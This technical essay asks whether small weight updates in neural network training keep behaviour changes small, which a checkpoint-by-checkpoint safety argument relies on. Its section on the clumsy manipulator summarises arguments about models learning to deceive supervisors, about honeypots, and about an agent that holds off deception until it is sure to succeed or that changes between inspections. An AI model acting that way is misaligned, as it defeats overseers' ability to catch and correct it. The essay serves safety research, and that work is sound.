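# Small Weight Updates and Large Changes in Behaviour in Neural Network Training

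## Why it matters whether small steps make small changes

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A small network that recognises handwritten digits may have tens of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. The program combines an input, such as an image or text, with the weights, layer by layer, using multiplication, addition and a few simple curved functions. In a language model, the result is a raw score, or logit, for every word or word fragment that might come next. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

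Nobody sets the weights by hand. As Hubinger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, developers specify an objective and leave it to an automatic procedure to find weights that do well on it. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network performs on a batch of examples. The standard procedure is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training algorithm moves every weight a short way against its slope:

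new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate η scales the move, and each move is called a step or update. Suppose a network had a single weight w and its loss were (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so with η = 0.1 the step takes w to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step lowers the loss further, and real training repeats this thousands or millions of times, with refinements to the rule. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes each step as a slight perturbation that makes the model perform a bit better on the example at hand.

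Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Many steps may separate two checkpoints, so a claim about what one step can do does not automatically apply to the change between checkpoints.

### The step-by-step safety argument

A thorough safety examination of a large network is slow and expensive, and a developer can hardly repeat it for every checkpoint of a long training run. One way out is to reason from each checkpoint to its successor:

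1. Checkpoint A is acceptable, as a thorough examination has established.
2. The next checkpoint, B, behaves almost exactly as A does, because training moved the weights only a little in between.
3. When two checkpoints behave almost alike, a modest check of B is enough to carry A's verdict over to it.

It follows that B is acceptable, and B can then take A's place in the next round of the argument.

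Premise 2 is the one at issue. If it holds, developers can follow a system from when it is still harmless, so they never have to assess a finished, capable network they know nothing about. If it fails at a single checkpoint and nobody notices, every later judgement will build on that mistake.

Even if small steps always made small changes, the whole argument would not be safe, because small changes add up. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful at the first checkpoint, and each later checkpoint adds half a percentage point. No comparison between neighbouring checkpoints looks alarming, but the figure reaches 21% after forty more checkpoints. The remedy is to compare each checkpoint with a fixed standard as well as with the previous checkpoint. Premise 2 still matters, because how far a model can overshoot that standard between checks depends on whether the premise is true.

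### Three claims about smoothness

"Small steps make small changes" may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that the output is a continuous function of the weights, so that for any tolerance, a small enough weight change keeps the output within it. This is true of an ordinary network with a fixed input, because addition, multiplication and the usual activation functions are all continuous. But continuity alone doesn't determine how small the weight change must be. For example, a toy network with one weight w and output 1/(1 + e^(−1000w)) is continuous everywhere, yet moving w from −0.005 to 0.005 raises the output from below 0.01 to above 0.99. If the 1000 is replaced by 1, the same move changes the output by only about 0.0025.

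The toy example does not have a small slope. Mathematicians state this stronger requirement as a bound, under which the output never changes by more than a constant K times the change in the weights. A function with such a bound is called Lipschitz continuous. If K is 2, a weight change of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. If K is a million, the same weight change could move the output by as much as 10,000, so the bound is too loose to show that a safety verdict still holds after the update. The actual change may be smaller than the bound allows, because training may never move the network along its steepest directions.

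Safety depends on behaviour, meaning what a system does with its outputs, whether that is an answer, an action or the whole course of a task. A program that always takes the more probable of two options will reverse its choice if their probabilities shift from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, although each has moved by only 0.002. Conversely, a model's confidence in one answer may climb from 0.6 to 0.95, a large change in output, while the answer stays the same. Behaviour can therefore change even when the slope is small, and stable behaviour is not evidence of a small slope.

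Researchers also use "continuity" to describe the pace of AI progress as a whole. Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview about Google DeepMind's safety plans, discusses "approximate continuity" in this sense, along with the prospect of accelerating improvement in capability. Progress across the industry could look smooth from year to year while individual training runs contained jumps, and the reverse is also possible. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum essay on why researchers disagree about such matters, accepts that continuity in one dimension need not imply continuity in another, but observes that people who assume it in one place tend to assume it elsewhere. The essay contrasts a continuous world with a discrete one, in which trends and alignment techniques usually stop working past a "generality cliff". It attributes the disagreement more to habits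 of mathematical thinking than to observations of the world. If that is right, premise 2 has to be tested by measurement, because appeals to intuition will not settle it.

### Measuring the change

Weight distance is how far apart two sets of weights are. Expressing it as one number requires a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. The most familiar is the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another norm takes the largest change in any single weight. The two can give very different results in large networks. If a billion weights each move by 0.001, the largest single change is 0.001, but the Euclidean distance is about 32. "A small step" therefore has no definite meaning unless the norm is specified.

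Output distance is how much two networks' outputs differ, for instance in the probabilities they assign. It can be measured as an average over a stated set of inputs or as the worst case. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, but on the remaining input one network gives a dangerous action probability 0 and the other gives it probability 1. The average difference is 0.0001 and the worst-case difference is 1. A developer who measured only the average would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

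The average also depends on which inputs it covers. Hubinger argues in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that simply making acceptable behaviour part of what training rewards gives a fairly weak guarantee, which holds only on average and only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training. An average output distance has the same limitation. Two checkpoints may answer ten thousand polite questions almost identically and still answer a hostile one differently. The worst case over all possible inputs would be more reassuring, but no test can establish it because nobody can try every input. Establishing it requires a mathematical proof, such as those behind certified regions, which are sets of weights that all provably meet a stated requirement.

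For behaviour there is a recent definition. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, start from a sequence of checkpoints and a metric B that gives each of them a score, such as a refusal rate or a count of safety violations. A behavioural shift occurs when the score changes between one checkpoint and the next by more than a threshold ε:

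|B(new checkpoint) − B(old checkpoint)| > ε

The threshold depends on the metric and on how the system is used. They illustrate this with invented figures for a language model that gives medical advice. The metric is the share of urgent cases in which the model correctly tells the user to call for immediate help, and the threshold, ε, is 10 percentage points. The original model scores 85%. Further training on medical knowledge raises this to 90%, which is too small a change to count as a shift. A new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%, and this 70-point fall clearly counts as one.

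The collapse in this example follows a change of prompt, with no change to the weights, so it does not show a small weight change having a large effect. Ciaperoni and colleagues use "checkpoint" more broadly than most engineers do, for any successive version of a system. The only weight change in the example, the medical training, moves the score by 5 points. Whether that counts as a shift depends on the threshold, and it would if ε were 4 points.

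The definition also compares each version only with the one just before it, so the slow drift from 1% to 21% harmful answers would go undetected. An overall percentage can also hide differences between checkpoints, since two might both score 90% while failing different patients. The same framework allows each prompt to be scored separately, which would reveal those differences, but only if the test included the relevant prompts.

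### Capability continuity and the clumsy manipulator

An exchange in the comments on Cotra's 2022 essay shows how much safety reasoning can depend on premise 2. Cotra warns that a model trained on human feedback may learn to "play the training game", doing whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving the people who give it. One commenter proposed a reason gradient descent might never produce such a model.

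The argument starts with gradient descent, a local search that follows a nearly continuous path from a random network rather than jumping to the best possible one. The commenter then assumed "capability continuity", meaning that any capability, as measured by a benchmark or test suite, varies continuously with the weights. The commenter conceded that this is not exactly true but thought it approximately true of almost every task so far. Since manipulating people is a capability, the commenter concluded that training must pass through a model that fools only careless supervisors, an "incompetent manipulator", before it can reach one that fools careful ones.

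A clumsy manipulator is easy to catch. Trainers could plant honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), search for inputs that bring out manipulation, and assign careful supervisors at random. If they penalise what they find heavily enough, the clumsy manipulator earns less reward than a random network. Gradient descent moves towards higher reward, so it will not produce a clumsy manipulator, and it cannot reach a skilled one without passing through that stage.

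This argument is attractive because nobody has to detect skilled deception. It does require trainers to make the effort, and the commenter remarked that almost no one was doing so at the time. It also depends on more than continuity. Adam Jermyn replied in the same thread that even if capabilities were formally continuous, this would be little comfort if the slope suddenly became enormous. He saw particular reason to expect steep slopes in models with memory, which do much of their learning outside gradient descent. A slight improvement in such a model's ability to learn could, after long use, greatly improve what the model can do.

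Suppose, as a made-up example, that manipulative skill is scored from 0 to 1 and that supervisors reliably catch a model that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Because training moves in separate steps, a model could in principle jump over that range. To do so in one step of length 0.001, its skill would have to rise at an average rate of at least 300 per unit of weight distance, which is steep and may never happen. But if supervisors look for manipulation only at checkpoints, and training takes a thousand such steps in the same direction between two of them, the weights move a distance of 1. An average rate of 0.3 is then enough for the model to pass through the whole range between checks. It is therefore much harder for a model to avoid penalties that act throughout training than inspections at intervals.

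Ivan Vendrov, defending the argument against Jermyn, said he would not stake the future on capability increasing continuously. But he would be very surprised if a single gradient step greatly increased capability, even in a model that learns a great deal between steps, and he wanted to see empirical evidence. Months later, another commenter, dsj, accepted that capability increases continuously but denied that behaviour must change continuously too. dsj argued that an agent might not attempt deception until it judged that it would succeed, in which case there would be no clumsy attempts to penalise.

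Jermyn and Vendrov disagree about how steeply a network's output changes with its weights, which is partly a matter of calculation. If the inputs and weights are bounded, the network's structure limits how much a given weight change can change its output.

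## How far a bounded weight change can move the output

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v turns the input x into v × max(0, u × x), which equals uvx when u and x are positive. Deeper networks multiply more weights together, one per layer, so the output is a piecewise polynomial in the weights, and the pieces join without gaps where units switch on or off. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that, in a plain layered network, the output of a ReLU unit in layer d is a piecewise polynomial of degree at most d in the weights.

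Polynomials are continuous, but a single Lipschitz constant rarely holds for all of their values. For example, if u and v are weights and x is an input, the slope of uvx with respect to v is ux, which grows without limit as u or x grows. A constant exists if the inputs and weights both have a maximum size. The same is true of attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its own size, which can magnify small changes. A vector of size 0.001 comes out with size 1, so a change of size 0.002 can reverse the output. Engineers usually add a small constant to the divisor, which keeps the slope finite, though it may still be very steep.

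For a plain ReLU network, Gonon and colleagues give the constant explicitly. Suppose the network has L layers of at most W units each, and the absolute values of the weights entering any one unit add up to at most R, where R is at least 1. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and no weight changes sign, then

output change ≤ L × W² × R^(L−1) × largest change in any single weight

The power of R appears because a disturbance in the first layer passes through L − 1 later layers, each of which can magnify it up to R times. With ten layers, 1,000 units per layer and R = 2, the constant is about 5 billion. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the bound on the change in output is 512,000. A signal in this network can at most double in each layer, so no output can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in size. Two such networks can therefore differ by at most 2,048 in any output, so the bound of 512,000 is correct but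 useless.

Lipschitz bounds are less informative for large language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while limiting the size of the weight matrices so that they could calculate a Lipschitz bound. This bound limits how far a change in the input can move the output, but it is also relevant to weight changes, because a weight change in an early layer reaches the later layers as a change in their input. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 predicted the next token (a word or word fragment) correctly 21% of the time on internet text. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside that model was only 160, so it was operating far from its worst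 case. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, so researchers generally settle for loose upper bounds.

### Relative changes multiply through the layers

A more informative estimate compares each change with the size of what it changes. Start with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a × b × x. If a changes by Δa and b by Δb, the new output divided by the old one is

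(1 + Δa/a) × (1 + Δb/b)

and the relative change in the output is this product minus 1. With a third number there would be a third factor. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, extend the argument to real layers, where matrices take the place of single numbers. They measure a matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of all its entries, and write r for the norm of a layer's change divided by the norm of the layer. Under ideal conditions,

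relative output change ≤ (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1

If every layer changes by 1%, the estimate is 1.01⁵⁰ − 1, or about 64%, for 50 layers, and about 170% for 100. Adding the separate changes would give only 50% and 100%. The estimate is higher because later layers act on a signal that earlier layers have already altered.

| Relative change in each layer | 2 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
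| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 64% | 170% |
| 10% | 21% | about 116-fold | about 13,800-fold |

These figures are upper bounds, which a network reaches only if the changes to all the layers push the output in the same direction. In a chain of 100 single multipliers, if half grow by 1% and half shrink by 1%, the output falls by only 0.5%. But gradient descent moves every layer in a direction that lowers the same loss, so a developer can't count on the changes cancelling.

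The full theorem multiplies the right-hand side by (β/α × κ²)^L. Here α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the activation function can scale a signal or a difference between two signals, and κ is an upper limit on the condition number of every matrix involved. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least. The extra factor equals 1 only under the ideal conditions α = β and κ = 1, when every matrix stretches all directions equally. With α = β, κ = 2 and 50 layers, it is about 10³⁰, and a large random square matrix usually has a condition number in the thousands. The theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU turns some non-zero signals into zero. Bernstein and colleagues therefore use the product without the extra factor as a model of how fast a network's gradient changes. They call this model "deep relative trust" and state that it is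 an assumption.

They also tested the claim about depth by training two plain networks, one with 2 layers and one with 16, to recognise handwritten digits, and freezing each at ten checkpoints. At each checkpoint they moved every layer along its gradient by a chosen fraction of the layer's size, then recorded the loss and the change in the first layer's gradient. Both grew roughly exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, and much more mildly in the 2-layer network. This supports the claim, although the experiment did not look at individual outputs.

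Modern networks are usually deeper than 16 layers, but they also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the layer only contributes a correction. Suppose each of 100 layers adds a correction equal to a tenth of its input, multiplying the signal by 1.1. Increasing the strength of every correction by 1% raises the multiplier to 1.101, which changes the final output by 9.5%, far less than the 170% change without skip connections. Bernstein and colleagues suspected that skip connections had this kind of effect. They built an optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) that changes every layer's weights by a fixed fraction per step. On their plain networks, the best fraction shrank with depth, as the formula predicts. Yet 1% was the best starting value on all four of their more realistic benchmarks, which included a transformer. They left the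 effect of skip connections to future work.

A 1% step can be small enough for training and still be large by the standard of the safety argument. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* that a 40-layer network obeying the product model should lower its loss when each weight moves by 1% in the right direction. The product model allows the gradient to change by up to 49% during such a step. Training succeeds if the loss goes down, which is a much weaker condition than the outputs staying close to their previous values.

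### How far Adam moves a single weight

In plain gradient descent a weight moves by η times its slope, so a slope a thousand times steeper produces a step a thousand times longer. Developers of large models mostly use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, or a close variant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. With g for the current slope and the usual settings, they are:

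- m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × g
- s = 0.999 × previous s + 0.001 × g²

The first tracks the recent slope and the second its recent square. Both start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to compensate. It then changes the weight by

−η × m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny number, 0.00000001 by default, that prevents division by zero. If the slope has been steady at g for some time, m is g, √s is the absolute value of g, and the weight moves by η. It makes no difference whether g is 1,000 or 0.001. If the slope keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. In ordinary conditions, then, η is roughly the most that any weight moves in one step.

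The limit has exceptions. Suppose the slope for some weight has been zero for thousands of steps, perhaps because the weight handles a rare word, and then the word appears and the slope becomes g. Then m is 0.1g and √s is about 0.032g, so the weight moves by about 3.2η. A slope that grows by 11% at every step can push m/√s even higher, to about 7.3, although Kingma and Ba present the first case as the worst. The popular variant AdamW also shrinks every weight at each step, typically by about a thousandth of a percent, whatever the slope. Even with these exceptions, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight still needs on the order of a thousand steps in one direction to move by 0.1.

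### A small change to every entry of a large matrix

A small limit on the change to each weight can still allow a large change in a layer's output, because the layer applies its weights together as a matrix. The relevant measure is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Consider a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a realistic size for a language model, filled with random numbers of typical size 1/64. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses the standard result that the spectral norm of such a matrix is about the typical size of an entry times the sum of the square roots of the matrix's two dimensions. Here that is 1/64 × (64 + 64), or 2.

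If Adam now moves every entry up or down by 0.0001, each entry changes by 0.6% of its typical size. The update's Frobenius norm is 0.41, which is also 0.6% of the matrix's norm of 64, whatever the pattern of signs. The update's spectral norm depends heavily on that pattern.

If the signs are random, the same formula gives 0.0001 × 128, or 0.013, which is 0.6% of the matrix's spectral norm. Suppose instead that every row and every column is assigned a sign, and each entry moves up where the two signs agree and down where they differ. This update is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. When it multiplies a vector whose entries are equal in size and follow the column signs, all 4,096 contributions to each output have the same sign, so none cancel. The update's spectral norm is 0.0001 × 4,096, or 0.41, about 20% of the original matrix's. Five such steps with the same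 pattern would match the original matrix's spectral norm, although no entry would have moved by more than 0.0005.

The effect on that vector is larger still. A random matrix of this kind roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, so an update that adds a component 0.41 times the vector's length changes the layer's output by about 41%. For a random vector unrelated to the pattern, the update's contributions mostly cancel, and the output changes by about 0.6%. A test on inputs mostly unrelated to the latest training examples could therefore miss most of a step's effect.

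Training tends to produce the orderly pattern. When a network learns from one example, the gradient for a weight matrix is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of incoming activations, so it has rank one. Yang and colleagues point out that under plain gradient descent, the update is perfectly aligned with the activation vector that produced it and stretches that vector by the update's full spectral norm. Adam's first step on a single example keeps only the signs of the gradient, and the signs of a rank-one matrix form the row-and-column pattern above. Real batches contain many examples, whose patterns partly cancel and partly reinforce each other, so actual updates fall between 0.6% and 20% in a case like this. Newhouse and colleagues note that AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its updates, while some newer optimizers limit it.

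The product estimate also needs its assumption about condition numbers here. The estimate uses the Frobenius norm, in which both updates are a 0.6% change. A rank-one matrix maps most directions to zero, so its condition number is infinite and the theorem does not apply to it. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues concede that updates may break the assumption and hope that a little noise will restore it. Noise would make the condition number finite, but the number could still be enormous, and the bound would then be far too loose to use.

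### Why wide networks change through tiny movements

By the same arithmetic, the wider a layer is, the less each weight has to change to move the output by a given amount. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of n hidden units, divided by √n to keep its size reasonable, and the weights and activations are both of typical size 1. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its unit's activation divided by √n. With 10,000 units, a step that changes every weight by about 0.001 changes the output by 0.1. With 100 million units, changes of about 0.00001 have the same effect. As n grows, the largest change to any single weight approaches zero, while the Euclidean length of the step and the change in the output both stay at 0.1.

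*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) analyses networks as their width goes to infinity. The kernel is a function of two inputs that gives the effect of a training step at one on the network's output at the other. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the weights change, but in the infinite limit, with the scaling the paper uses, it converges to a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden activation then changes by a vanishing amount, but their collective change remains significant. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also reports experiments in which the deviations of single hidden units vanish but their combined norm does not.

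This limit is almost ideal for the step-by-step argument. A network with a constant kernel is as sensitive to a given training signal at the end of training as at the beginning, so no late step can change the output by an unexpectedly large amount. The network can still end up far from where it began, but it gets there by a predictable path.

Large networks in practice do not seem to work this way. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad family of rules for setting the initial weights and learning rates as width grows. They proved that every rule that lets the function change without making training unstable leads to one of two limits. In a kernel limit, the network's features, the patterns of hidden activation that represent its inputs, stay essentially as they were at random initialisation. In a feature-learning limit, they change by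 an amount that does not shrink with width. When Yang and Hu trained networks to represent words as vectors, the vectors for American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit but remained essentially random in the kernel limit. They regard the failure to learn features as a fatal weakness of the kernel limit as a description of real networks, since much of the value of pretraining a language model lies in the features it learns.

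Their preferred rule, maximal update parametrization, lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations growing out of control. Yang and colleagues later showed that, for large hidden layers with square weight matrices, this amounts to keeping the spectral norms of each matrix and its updates about the same as the width grows. Individual weights still move less in wider models. A rank-one update with a spectral norm of 0.41 changes each weight in a matrix 65,536 wide by only about 0.000006. That is 0.16% of a typical weight, compared with 0.6% for the matrix 4,096 wide. The same limit on per-weight movement would therefore give less assurance in a larger model. The theorems describe infinitely wide networks trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width, so they do not establish what will happen in a long training run of a finite model.

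### The same function at different distances

A weight change that is small in a chosen norm can still have a large effect on the output, even in a network with just two weights. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 returns every positive input unchanged. A second unit with an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0.001 computes the same function, since the factors cancel. Adding 0.001 to each outgoing weight raises the first unit's output by 0.1% but doubles the second's.

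Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) describe this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In any ReLU network, multiplying the weights entering a layer of hidden units by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The two units above are about 999 apart in Euclidean distance but compute the same function, while a weight change of 0.001 doubles the output of one of them. A large distance between weights therefore does not prove a large change in function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can also move the weights far without changing the function.

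Training also treats the equivalent networks differently. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that scaling a weight down scales its gradient up, the opposite of what a consistent rule would need. Suppose the input is 1, the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises, and η is 0.001. One step of plain gradient descent takes the first unit's output from 1 to 0.998. The second unit's outgoing weight has a gradient of 1,000, so the same step takes that weight from 0.001 to −0.999 and the output from 1 to −999. Adam would move the weight by only 0.001, which is far less damaging but still reduces the output to zero.

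A factor of 1,000 is an extreme imbalance, and standard ways of setting the initial weights are meant to avoid it. Comparing each change with the size of the weight also helps. The second unit's outgoing weight changed by 100% and the first unit's by 0.1%, and their outputs changed by the same percentages. But the product estimate usually compares whole layers, and one badly scaled unit among thousands would hardly affect a layer's norm.

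Gonon and colleagues measure distance in a way that rescaling does not affect. They multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output, then add up the absolute changes in these products. For the two units above, the product goes from 1 to 1.001 in one and from 1 to 2 in the other. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and no weight changes sign, the output cannot change by more than this total. A large network has too many paths to list, but they can calculate the total quickly when every weight shrinks or stays the same. This is the case in pruning, where engineers delete weights to make a network smaller. A training step raises some weights and lowers others, so the quick calculation may underestimate the total.

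Their pruning experiments show that the choice of measure matters in practice. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18, deleted between 10% and 80% of its weights, and retrained what remained. Deleting the smallest weights gave the same accuracy as deleting those that contributed least to the path total. They then rescaled the trained network at random, which left its function unchanged. The path method still removed the same weights, but the size method removed different ones and test accuracy dropped sharply. Their bound covers many image networks but excludes attention, so it does not yet apply to language models.

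Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling a network's weights can make the curvature of the loss at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any output. Curvature measured in the network's actual weights still matters during training, because gradient descent moves those weights.

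## Curvature and the edge of stability

Gradient descent computes each step from the slope of the loss at the current weights, but the slope changes as the weights move. Curvature is the rate of that change. Where the loss curves sharply upward, a step that starts downhill can cross the bottom of the valley and end at a higher loss than it started.

With a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. Curvature depends on direction when there are many weights, and the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the largest curvature in any direction.

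### The descent lemma

Classical optimisation theory offers a guarantee for small steps, known as the descent lemma. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it for plain gradient descent. If the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, then

new loss ≤ old loss − ½ × η × (2 − ηℓ) × (length of the gradient)²

As long as ℓ is below 2/η, the subtracted term is positive and the loss has to fall, unless the gradient is already zero.

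The one-weight loss ax²/2 shows where 2/η comes from. Its curvature is a everywhere, and its minimum is at x = 0. The slope is ax, so a step takes x to x − ηax. This multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so the distance from the minimum shrinks only if a is less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, and after ten steps the loss is down to 12% of its starting value. A curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, and the loss grows almost sevenfold in ten steps. Both factors are negative, so in both cases the weight crosses the minimum at every step.

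The limit on curvature must hold along the whole step. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) gives the example of the loss |x|, where x is a weight. With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.03 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 forever. The curvature is zero at both points, but every step crosses the kink between them, where the slope jumps. ReLU networks have many such kinks.

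### Sharpness rises to meet the learning rate

Developers usually find a learning rate by trial and error. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training and found that this process typically does not bring η below the threshold. According to Arora and colleagues, researchers had generally assumed that it did, since training worked.

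"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" studies full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the entire training set and so removes the randomness of ordinary training. Most of the networks were trained to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. The experiments varied the architecture, activation function and loss, and included a transformer trained on text. In almost all of them, the sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. Once the sharpness reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered there or slightly above. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer stretches. The paper calls this regime the edge of stability.

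In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. For roughly 200 steps before the loss spiked, the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady progress.

In another run, they waited until training had settled at the edge of stability and then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again, from 200 to the new threshold of 300, so the higher learning rate had evidently been limiting it.

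A small enough learning rate keeps a run inside the classical guarantee, but training then takes many more steps. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier in a way that approximates infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, plain gradient descent would need η below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, which has a stability threshold of 12.5, the same network finished in 329 steps, about a fiftieth as many.

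Sharpening has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness typically drops at the end of training as the network becomes confident on its training examples. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The effect of width is consistent with the infinite-width kernel limit, where the network's response to training hardly changes and no sharpening occurs.

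### Why training does not blow up

If the loss were exactly quadratic, training above the threshold would diverge within a few dozen steps. But the curvature of a real loss varies with the weights, and the oscillation moves the weights to where the curvature is lower.

Arora and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (1 + x²)y². The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so the minima form a valley floor along the x-axis. The curvature across the valley is 2(1 + x²), which makes it widest at x = 0 and narrower further away. The slope along x is 2xy², which is zero on the floor. Off the floor, gradient descent moves x towards the wider part whether y is positive or negative, so the changes in x add up even when swings in y cancel. Suppose η = 0.1 and x = 3, so that the curvature across the valley is 20, exactly at the threshold. If y is 0.1 or −0.1, a step moves x by only 0.006. If y is 0.5 or −0.5,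 the step moves x by 0.15, and the curvature falls to about 18.2.

In a neural network, progressive sharpening pushes the other way. Damian and colleagues describe the contest with two quantities: x, now the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form,

new x ≈ −(1 + ηy) × x

new y ≈ y + η × (α − βx²/2)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β measures how steeply sharpness varies across weight space. While x is tiny, y rises steadily. Once y is above zero, x grows at every step. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the squared term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness starts to fall. Eventually y drops below zero, x shrinks again, and the cycle restarts. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 100, the threshold is x = 0.1.

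Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization. They derive their equations by expanding the loss to third order, one order beyond the usual analysis. In tests on three small networks, including a two-layer transformer, the full version of the equations closely tracked the real loss and sharpness. The theory assumes progressive sharpening and covers only the case where a single eigenvalue is above the threshold. Their plots look considerably more chaotic when several eigenvalues are above it.

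In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) average out the oscillation and derive an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call a central flow. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the observed training loss is this smooth loss plus a contribution from the oscillation. The derivation is informal, but its numerical predictions closely match full-batch training on a range of practical architectures.

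This provides a smooth quantity for the step-by-step safety argument, but a saved checkpoint lies on the oscillating path, not the average one. Two checkpoints taken a few steps apart may lie on opposite sides of the valley. Part of the difference between them will then reverse at the next step and part will last, and comparing the checkpoints can't separate the two parts.

### A catapult with two weights

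A run can reach the edge of stability gradually, or it can start well above the threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues credit Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) with finding that in the second case, training sometimes avoids diverging by jumping to a flatter region, a process known as the catapult.

A network with two weights can illustrate this. It multiplies its input by w1 × w2 and is trained to return the input 1 unchanged, with the loss (w1 × w2 − 1)²/2. The learning rate is 0.95, so the sharpness threshold is 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11. If training starts at w1 = 1.6 and w2 = 0.4, the sharpness is 2.59, which is above the threshold.

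| Step | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.645 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.015 |
| Eventually | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps, drops sharply at the third, and then decays in shrinking oscillations. Where the loss is zero, the sharpness is w1² + w2², which is 2.01 at the final point, below the threshold. With infinitely small steps, the difference w1² − w2² would never change, and training would end near w1 = 1.66 and w2 = 0.60. The sharpness there is 3.12, which is above the threshold, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.95 cannot settle at that point. Each step multiplies the difference by 1 − (η × error)², where the error is the output minus 1, and the large errors in the first three steps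 change the difference from 2.4 to −0.22.

The escape is possible only if the loss has a flat enough minimum. In this example, w1² + w2² is at least 2 wherever the loss is zero, so no minimum is stable at a learning rate above 1.

The output column matters more for safety than the loss. In two steps the network went from returning 64% of its input to returning a small negative multiple of it, and one step later it was close to correct. Real networks would spread the disturbance over far more weights, and a learning rate of 0.95 is far higher than those used for language models. But a developer who resumes training from a sharp checkpoint at a much higher learning rate would create the same starting condition.

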